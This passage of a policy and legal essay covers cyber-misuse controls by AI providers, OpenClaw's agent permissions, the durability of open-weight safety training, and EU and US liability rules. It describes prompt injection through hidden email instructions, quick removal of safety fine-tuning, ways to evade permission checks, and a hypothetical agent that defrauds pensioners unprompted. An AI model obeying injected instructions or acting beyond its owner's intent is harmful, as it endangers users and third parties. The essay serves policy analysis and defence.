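Each approval applies to one organisation's account and covers a defined range of dual-use work. Anthropic (2026) told a customer by email that ransomware requests would stay blocked whatever the customer's status, and that customers could contest a block on work within their approval. The scheme originally had one level of access and now has three for the newest models. Organisations that use Anthropic's programming interface or enterprise plan can apply for any of the three, while customers on cheaper plans can apply only for the level called Defense Access.

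In April 2026 Anthropic was letting only about 40 organisations use Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws for general release. OpenAI began with a more open approach. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that OpenAI was adding tiers to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, so that users who passed stronger verification got stronger capabilities. Those in the highest tier could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions, for sensitive security tasks. OpenAI describes the programme as based on identity and trust.

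In August OpenAI gave vetted defenders a less restricted version of a newer model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, through an expanded programme called Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading models had frequently refused many defenders' requests. A few days earlier OpenAI had delayed another model, Astra, because it had shown critical hacking abilities in safety tests.

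Both companies want to see what verified customers do. Anthropic's application form, *Cyber Use Case*, stated in April 2026 that organisations whose data Anthropic does not retain were not then eligible. According to Botcrawl, OpenAI may also limit its more permissive models where it can see little about the user or the purpose, including on other companies' platforms. This condition is sensible because a provider can't learn from an initial check what a customer will do later. But it is awkward for testing firms that have promised their clients to keep weaknesses secret, and a store of such conversations would be valuable to thieves.

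The verification programmes also help the companies legally, because they are in effect very large vetted lists. British prosecutors are supposed to distinguish a supplier with a closed, vetted list of security professionals from one who posts a tool for anybody.

Some independent researchers have received approval quickly. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes being blocked, applying to Anthropic and receiving approval for dual-use work a few days later. He thought the remaining controls worked more like a suggestion not to write ransomware than a hard barrier.

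People who reach a model through another company can have more trouble. In *Cyber blocks*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a developer of security software complained that Claude now refused most of his requests. Anthropic had told him to apply through Cursor, but Cursor had no application process yet and planned to offer verification to enterprise teams first. One complaint does not show how common the problem is, but it does show that a small developer can be left unable to apply through either company.

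### Asking for the target's permission

The system owner's consent separates penetration testing from crime. A provider that has verified a customer's identity and line of work may still not know whether the customer has that consent for a given system. Professional credentials are poor evidence of it. An extortionist in Anthropic's 2026 report looked like an experienced security researcher on paper. He claimed to have collected legitimate rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies he was extorting.

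A provider could require customers to prove that they have permission to test a system. It could supply a code for them to publish on the website, as online services commonly do to confirm who controls a site, or ask for a signed statement of which systems they may test and when. It could then stop the agent from connecting to anything else. Careful testers already have the paperwork, because the German court advised documenting each client's permission. In the 2025 campaign, the operators only had to say that they were testers. If Anthropic had demanded proof for each target, the operators would have needed about 30 forgeries or some way to disguise where the agent was working.

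The more serious weakness is that a customer who controls the machine running the agent's commands can make one network look like another. The check is reliable when the agent's tools run on the provider's computers, because the provider then controls every connection. But a coding agent often runs its commands on the customer's machine, and the provider sees only the commands and their results. A permission check would still slow large campaigns, and if the provider discovered that a customer had lied, it would have a clear reason to act.

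Checking whether a user has permission would do nothing about security research that has no target. Someone who looks for flaws in a copy of a web browser on her own laptop is not breaking into anything and needs nobody's permission. But any flaw she finds also exists on millions of other people's computers, and the program she writes to demonstrate it could work against all of them. In this case, an AI provider can only decide how far to trust her and how complete a demonstration its model should write.

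A strict rule would burden independent researchers most, because they don't have a client who can sign a form, as a testing firm does. If a researcher notices that a hospital seems to have left patient records exposed, the hospital may not answer her emails. Some companies publish standing permission for outsiders to test their systems within certain rules, and a provider could accept that as proof, but companies that have never thought of doing this probably don't have the best security.

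But she has no general right to test the hospital's system, and in Britain she might commit an offence by trying. A provider that refuses to let its agent connect to the system denies her little that the law allows. It denies her much more if it also refuses to explain malware or examine published code, which she may lawfully do without anyone's permission. A provider could therefore require proof of permission before its agent acts on someone else's live system, and rely on the lighter customer checks it already makes when the agent only reads and analyses code.

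## Agent frameworks and model weights that leave the maker's hands

A company that hosts an agent can ask a customer to prove that she has permission to test a network. If she runs an open-source agent on her own computer with a downloaded model, nobody can ask her for that proof. The developers of the agent and the model made their last effective choices before she installed anything, when they set the software's default behaviour, trained the model to refuse certain requests, and chose the licence terms.

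### OpenClaw's default permissions

OpenClaw is a free agent framework that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released in late 2025. A non-profit foundation now runs it. A user installs it on her own machine, connects a model of her choice, and sends it instructions through apps such as WhatsApp or Slack. It can read her mail, open her files and run commands.

According to OpenClaw's own account of its design, the agent by default runs commands without asking its owner for approval and without sandboxing, which would confine the commands to a sealed-off environment. In OpenClaw's security guidance, the developers describe running commands without approval as "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate choice about user experience for an assistant with one trusted owner. Strangers are more restricted. Someone who messages the agent for the first time receives a pairing code and cannot use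 the agent yet.

An owner who wants tighter control can choose among the four modes described in OpenClaw's *Session permission modes*:

| Mode | Files the agent can use | Who reviews its commands |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Reads files in one folder | Nobody, because it cannot run any |
| Ask me | Reads and changes files in one folder | A person, except for commands on an approved list |
| Auto-review | Reads and changes files in one folder | A language model, which can allow, refuse or ask a person |
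| Full access | Any file | Nobody |

In OpenClaw, full access requires administrator rights. When the agent needs approval to change its own setup, a chat reply such as "yes" does not count, and the model cannot approve an increase in its own permissions. These rules help protect against an agent that misunderstands its task or a colleague who shares the agent, but not against a malicious owner, who is normally the administrator. A few limits have no setting to disable them, such as a rule that keeps folders containing passwords out of the sandbox. But OpenClaw's MIT licence lets anyone edit the source code, so a determined owner can remove those too.

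The default is debatable. Constant prompts can teach people to click "allow" without reading, but an agent with full access may carry out instructions hidden in an email from someone its owner has no reason to trust, an attack known as prompt injection. The developers do not usually treat such an attack as a vulnerability unless it also gets past a security boundary, and the default settings include few such boundaries. OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* advises owners to deny several powerful tools to any agent that handles untrusted content, which includes any agent that reads email. Building this advice into the default would protect people who never open the manual. NVIDIA already distributes a hardened version, so tighter settings are feasible.

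OpenClaw stores session records on the owner's disk, so the foundation, unlike a host, has no session logs to search. It does control new releases and ClawHub, a registry where people share add-ons. If it learned that an add-on stole passwords, it could remove the add-on from ClawHub but not from computers that already had it. Tornado Cash's founders had similar partial control through their website.

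### Muse Spark Open's training and licence

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time, and promotes running it on Apple desktop computers. At four bits per parameter, the weights take up about 408 gigabytes, so running the model requires an expensive desktop but not a data centre. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

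| What Meta chose | What a downloader can do |
|---|---|
| Extra safety training before release | Train the model further and weaken it |
| An acceptable-use policy | Ignore it, at the risk of a lawsuit if Meta finds out |
| A separate agreement for companies that sell access to the model and pass a $20 million revenue threshold | Stay below the threshold, or use the model only in-house |
| A "Built with Muse" label | Leave it off, in breach of the licence |
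| Support for further training | Use it for any purpose |

Chen (2026) reports in *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* that Muse Spark had safety training and that Meta said the model met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. Lambert (2026) describes the licence terms in a Harvard lecture, *Open Language Models*, and warns that courts have not tested many terms of this kind. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), Meta also released support for fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and reinforcement learning. A hospital could use this support to adapt the model to medical notes, and someone else could use it to undo the safety training.

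### Whether the safeguards last

Safety training mostly teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and leaves in place the knowledge needed to answer them. In 2024, Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research reported removing the safety training from Llama 3 70B, an earlier Meta model, in 30 minutes on a single processor.

Attempts to make safeguards more durable have had mixed results. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2025) retested two methods whose inventors had reported strong resistance to further training. Small changes in how the testers did that training defeated them. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) examined methods meant to make a model forget dangerous material. The researchers could undo leading methods with a trivial amount of fine-tuning, within 16 steps.

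Leaving dangerous material out of the training data works much better than adding safeguards after training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered texts related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, with no observed loss of ability in other subjects. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, about 300 million tokens (fragments of words). But they could still use dangerous information supplied in their input, so an agent framework with a search tool could restore some of what the developer left out.

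It is also unclear how far the result extends to a model like Muse Spark Open, which has more than 100 times as many parameters. Filtering works better on knowledge than on skills. A developer can remove papers about a pathogen from the training data, but hacking draws on the same understanding of code as ordinary programming, which is what Meta built this model for.

Evidence from 2026 has not overturned this picture. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, still writes that malicious actors can easily remove safety fine-tuning. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that when the Chinese developer tests models it may release, it will leave out the safeguards of its online service, because other people could run the models without them.

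### What a release adds to what people already have

Weak safeguards matter less if a model can do no more harm than models people have already downloaded. OpenAI tested whether this was true of its open-weight gpt-oss models before releasing them in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's high-risk level. It was at most slightly more capable in biology than other open models.

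OpenAI wanted to release the model, and outsiders may later find better ways to train it. But a test like this measures what a hostile user could end up with, so it is far more informative than checking whether the unmodified model refuses harmful requests.

Meta's evidence is harder to interpret. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* covers the earlier hosted version, which Meta judged likely to reach its "high risk" category for chemical and biological capabilities without safeguards. Meta considered the remaining risk acceptable after adding several layers of protection, but anyone who downloads Muse Spark Open can discard any layer that runs outside the model. The case for release is much stronger if the open version met Meta's thresholds after a serious attempt to strip its safety training, as in OpenAI's test, than if it met them only because of that training.

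DeepSeek's new framework, published in December 2026, builds the comparison with other models into its release decisions. According to TechNode, it has three tiers, which DeepSeek applies separately to hacking, chemical and biological risks, manipulation and loss of control:

1. A model below the strongest comparable open-weight model can go out.
2. A model that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis, safeguards and approval.
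3. For a model at the global frontier, DeepSeek must document a sufficient margin of safety before publishing the weights.

Judging a model only by what it adds overlooks how small gains accumulate. If ten developers in turn each release a model 5% more capable than the last, the tenth is about 63% more capable than the starting point (1.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.63). DeepSeek's lowest tier avoids this problem because a model there does not exceed the capability already available. The middle tier could have the problem unless reviewers also consider the total risk.

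How much an open release helps a malicious user also depends on what he could already get from a closed model without being caught, since the host can refuse his requests or ban him. For a dangerous ability that hosts block well, the first open release could add a great deal of access, even though Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag between closed and open models at about four months.

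### The AI Act on components and models

Suppose a Dublin firm combines OpenClaw and Muse Spark Open into a product that ranks job applicants, and sells it to employers. The EU AI Act treats such recruitment systems as high-risk, so the firm, as provider, will have to manage risks, keep records and arrange human oversight. The 2026 amendments postponed these duties until December 2027.

Article 25(4) deals with the firm's suppliers. A provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies tools, services or components for it must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The rule exempts people who make components available to the public under a free and open-source licence, so the OpenClaw Foundation does not need such an agreement. But the exemption does not cover general-purpose AI models, so Meta could not rely on it.

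The distinction is reasonable, because volunteers who publish a date parser cannot negotiate with every company that uses it, and a recruitment firm can learn most of what they know by reading the code. The firm would learn almost nothing from a large model's weights about how the model behaves with applicants from different backgrounds. But a written agreement requires the supplier to know who its customers are, and Meta may never hear of the Dublin firm, so standard documents posted with the weights may be the most it can realistically offer.

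Separate rules have applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. A provider must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to firms that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a summary of what it used for training

A free and open-source release is exempt from the first two. According to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Commission's guidelines require the licence to let people freely access, use, modify and redistribute the model, but allow reasonable safety-related limits on use. Meta's ban on dangerous uses might therefore be acceptable, but its $20 million threshold is unrelated to safety and probably disqualifies the licence.

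The exemption also disappears for models with "systemic risk", as Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, points out. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token of training text. With 42 billion active parameters, a model passes the line after about 40 trillion tokens:

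6 × 42,000,000,000 × 40,000,000,000,000 ≈ 1.01 × 10<sup>25</sup>

That is a plausible amount for a leading model in 2026. Providers above the line must test their models, including by attacking them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The duty to reduce risks does cover misuse. But a provider of open weights has to do most of that work before release. (The ban on intimate images applies separately.)

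### When a modifier becomes a provider

If the Dublin firm fine-tunes the model, it may become a model provider itself. According to Orrick, the Commission looks for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it treats a modifier as a provider if the modification takes more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. The modifier's duties then cover the modification. If the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, so the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet the stricter duties.

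This threshold is a poor measure of how dangerous a modification is. Meta reported that Llama 3 70B took 6.4 million hours of processor time to train, so a modifier would need more than 2.1 million hours to exceed the threshold. Volkov removed the model's safety training in half an hour, using less than a four-millionth of that processor time. The threshold works better for identifying companies that have in effect built a new model. The Commission can still consider other evidence, but a modifier who relies on the published number will usually conclude that it has no duties as a model provider.

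Below the threshold, responsibility is unclear. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider must still keep the documentation accurate, even for changes made by someone else, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. The Act does not require modifiers to report their changes to the original provider. A commercial provider can require this by contract, along with audits and compensation for fines, but an open-source provider that adds too many conditions could lose its exemption.

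### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act sets obligations for companies but gives an injured person no general right to compensation. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, provides one. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it did not yet apply as of 6 December. Versions that Meta put on the market in October come under the 1985 directive, which does not clearly cover software.

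The new directive expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can presume a defect or a causal link if the injured person shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

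Component makers are liable as well as makers of finished products. If a company sells a home assistant built on a defective model, the claimant can sue both the company and the model's developer. The developer can defend itself by showing that the defect came from the assistant's design or from the company's instructions. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes its manufacturer for this purpose. A firm that strips out a model's safeguards and sells the result would probably count as a manufacturer.

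The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist's library clearly qualifies for this exemption, and OpenClaw has a good case because a non-profit gives it away, although companies sponsor the work. A business that builds such software into a product is liable for the software's defects and cannot pass the claim to the volunteers as manufacturers. This puts the cost on someone who chose the component and earns money from it. Meta would have trouble claiming the exemption because of its licence and its business interest in the model. It could argue instead that weights are not a product. A recital excludes "mere source code", and courts will have to decide whether weights, which are a file of numbers that does nothing until another program runs it, are closer to source code or to finished software.

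A manufacturer owes the same compensation even if someone else helped cause the harm. Suppose a stranger emails hidden instructions to the home assistant, and the assistant deletes a family's photographs. If a court finds that the assistant was defective because it obeyed such emails, the seller must pay in full and can then try to recover the money from the stranger. The directive's recitals give the example of a hacker who exploits a security flaw. This is a large change from the old defence that a later person's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation.

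The claimant must first prove a defect, and a product is not defective merely because a criminal used it. The directive takes account of reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse, such as misuse by a child or through a lapse of concentration. Spending a weekend training a model to help with an attack is very different from those examples. A claimant would have a better argument if the model gave the same help without modification.

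The directive also covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to most property, and destroyed or corrupted private data. The victims of the parcel fraud lost money, so the directive would give them no claim against the author of the mailing function, even if she sold it commercially and it was defective. They would have to rely on national law about fault. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025.

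### The American component-parts doctrine

American courts have a narrower rule for suppliers of parts. Section 5 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of the case law, makes the seller of a component liable in two situations:

- the component itself is defective, and the defect causes the harm
- the seller substantially takes part in building the component into the product, this makes the product defective, and the defect causes the harm

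DuPont sold Teflon to a small company called Vitek, which used it in jaw implants that broke down inside patients. After Vitek went bankrupt, patients sued DuPont. Courts mostly rejected the claims because Teflon was safe for many other uses and DuPont had not designed the implants. Defending itself still cost DuPont far more than it had earned from the sales. Some suppliers stopped selling materials to implant makers, and in 1998 Congress passed a law to protect suppliers. Developers of free software could reasonably cite this history, since they earn even less from each use.

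A component supplier does not have to investigate every product its customer makes. Publishing general instructions for fine-tuning a model would probably not count as substantial participation in someone else's fraud tool or medical chatbot, but sending engineers to help design the chatbot might. The doctrine gives makers less protection if the component itself is defective, and here OpenClaw may be more exposed than Muse Spark Open. A framework that obeys commands hidden in an email arguably does not work as it should, whereas a model that becomes dangerous only after someone retrains it is more like Teflon, a sound material that became dangerous through a later use.

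American courts still disagree about when software is a product. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the activities that may fall outside products liability, which is one reason to ask whether negligence law would suit it better.

### Four answers to who should pay for misuse

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the AI research groups fast.ai and Answer.AI, argued in *What Policy Makers Need to Know About AI* (2024) that lawmakers should distinguish releasing a model from deploying it. A model's weights are a file of numbers, and they affect people only when someone builds them into a system and uses it. That person knows whether the system will diagnose patients or write poems. Rules on deployment can therefore match the risk of each use, while rules on release make it harder for universities and small companies to study and adapt the largest developers' models or compete with them.

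Howard is right about most ordinary uses. The Dublin recruitment firm knows far more about its product than Meta does, it has customers and an address, and regulators can inspect it. His approach is weaker against people who are already breaking the law, since someone planning an attack will not register as a deployer. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, where the developer can do so, is the only precaution that lasts, and it has to be taken before release.

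Negligence law would hold the developer liable for harm caused by its carelessness. Ramakrishnan defends it as the main basis for AI liability because it can adapt to a technology with many uses and because it takes account of benefits to other people. Suppose a free model would bring its developer $2 million and its users $100 million, and cause $5 million of harm through misuse that no reasonable precaution would prevent. A careful developer could release it without paying for that harm. The objection is that the victims then bear the $5 million and, in other cases, victims may be unable to prove what a careful developer would have done.

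That second problem should shrink as good practice becomes established. In 2025 OpenAI tested what a hostile user could train gpt-oss to do, and a developer of a much more capable model would now struggle to explain why it never ran a similar check. Ramakrishnan also wants courts to let a case reach a jury without further proof of carelessness when a model does something closely comparable to a crime. This would help a person harmed by an agent's own conduct more than the victim of someone who used the agent as a tool.

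Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, defends this rule for advanced AI in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Courts know much less than developers about which precautions are possible, so if courts ask only whether a developer was careless, developers may get by with the customary precautions. A developer that pays for all the harm has a reason to look for precautions nobody has thought of, and to hold back a model if there are none.

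In the example above, however, strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay $5 million to earn $2 million. The developer would therefore keep the model to itself, and the public would lose a net $95 million of benefit. This problem is especially serious for open releases because their developers collect so little of the value. Strict liability is easier to justify when a model does serious harm that no user wanted, since there is no wrongdoer to pay instead. Even then, the largest harms could bankrupt the developer before it had compensated everyone.

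The fourth proposal puts liability on whoever modifies the model. If a programmer removes safeguards and publishes the result, she made the dangerous choice and knew what she was doing. Holding her liable also leaves the original developer free to publish a model that other people can improve. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, find several difficulties with regulating modifiers. Modifiers are numerous and spread across many countries, they may lack the information to recognise a risk they have created, and heavy duties would fall hardest on small firms. Some modifiers raise the risk by accident when they make a model more capable for a legitimate purpose.

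Williams and colleagues expect regulators will need to make original developers guard against dangerous modifications, and would add targeted duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That division is more convincing than making either group fully liable. Liability for modifiers works well against a company that sells an "uncensored" model under its own name, but offers little to a victim if the modifier is anonymous. The original developer should therefore still have to show that it took reasonable care over predictable modifications.

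### American bills on developer liability

As of 6 December 2026, no federal law set general rules on AI developers' liability. The bills described here differ in whether they deal with people who misuse a model or with harm that no user intended.

California came closest to a statute on misuse. SB 1047, which Howard opposed, would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The duty would have covered modified versions unless someone had fine-tuned the model using at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. The bill excluded harm from information reasonably accessible to the public, which would have made the risk added by the model part of the legal test. Governor Gavin Newsom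 vetoed it in September 2024. The law he signed a year later, SB 53, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but does not make them compensate victims of misuse.

The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the US Senate in 2025 by Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. People could sue a developer over a defective design or a missing warning. A business that deploys a system could be liable as a developer if it substantially changed the system or intentionally misused it. The bill would therefore move some responsibility to people who reconfigure a model, but a victim of misuse would still have to show that the original product was defective.

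Ramakrishnan cites another federal proposal, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would require developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users" and have the FTC enforce that duty. The wording suits cases about chatbots and suicide better than cases about fraud, because someone who receives a fraudulent message is not the model's user.

A Rhode Island bill of 2025, S 358, would have made developers strictly liable to non-users for some of a model's unintended acts. It covered acts that would be civil wrongs if a person committed them, and that neither the user nor anyone who had modified the model intended or could reasonably have expected. A developer would have been liable if an agent told to raise money for a charity had defrauded pensioners without being instructed to, but this rule would not have applied if a fraudster had ordered the fraud. The bill did not pass.

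California's rule is more modest. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault. If an OpenClaw agent with the default settings wiped a stranger's server, the stranger would still have to prove a claim against the owner, the foundation or the model's developer, but none of them could use the agent's autonomy as a defense.
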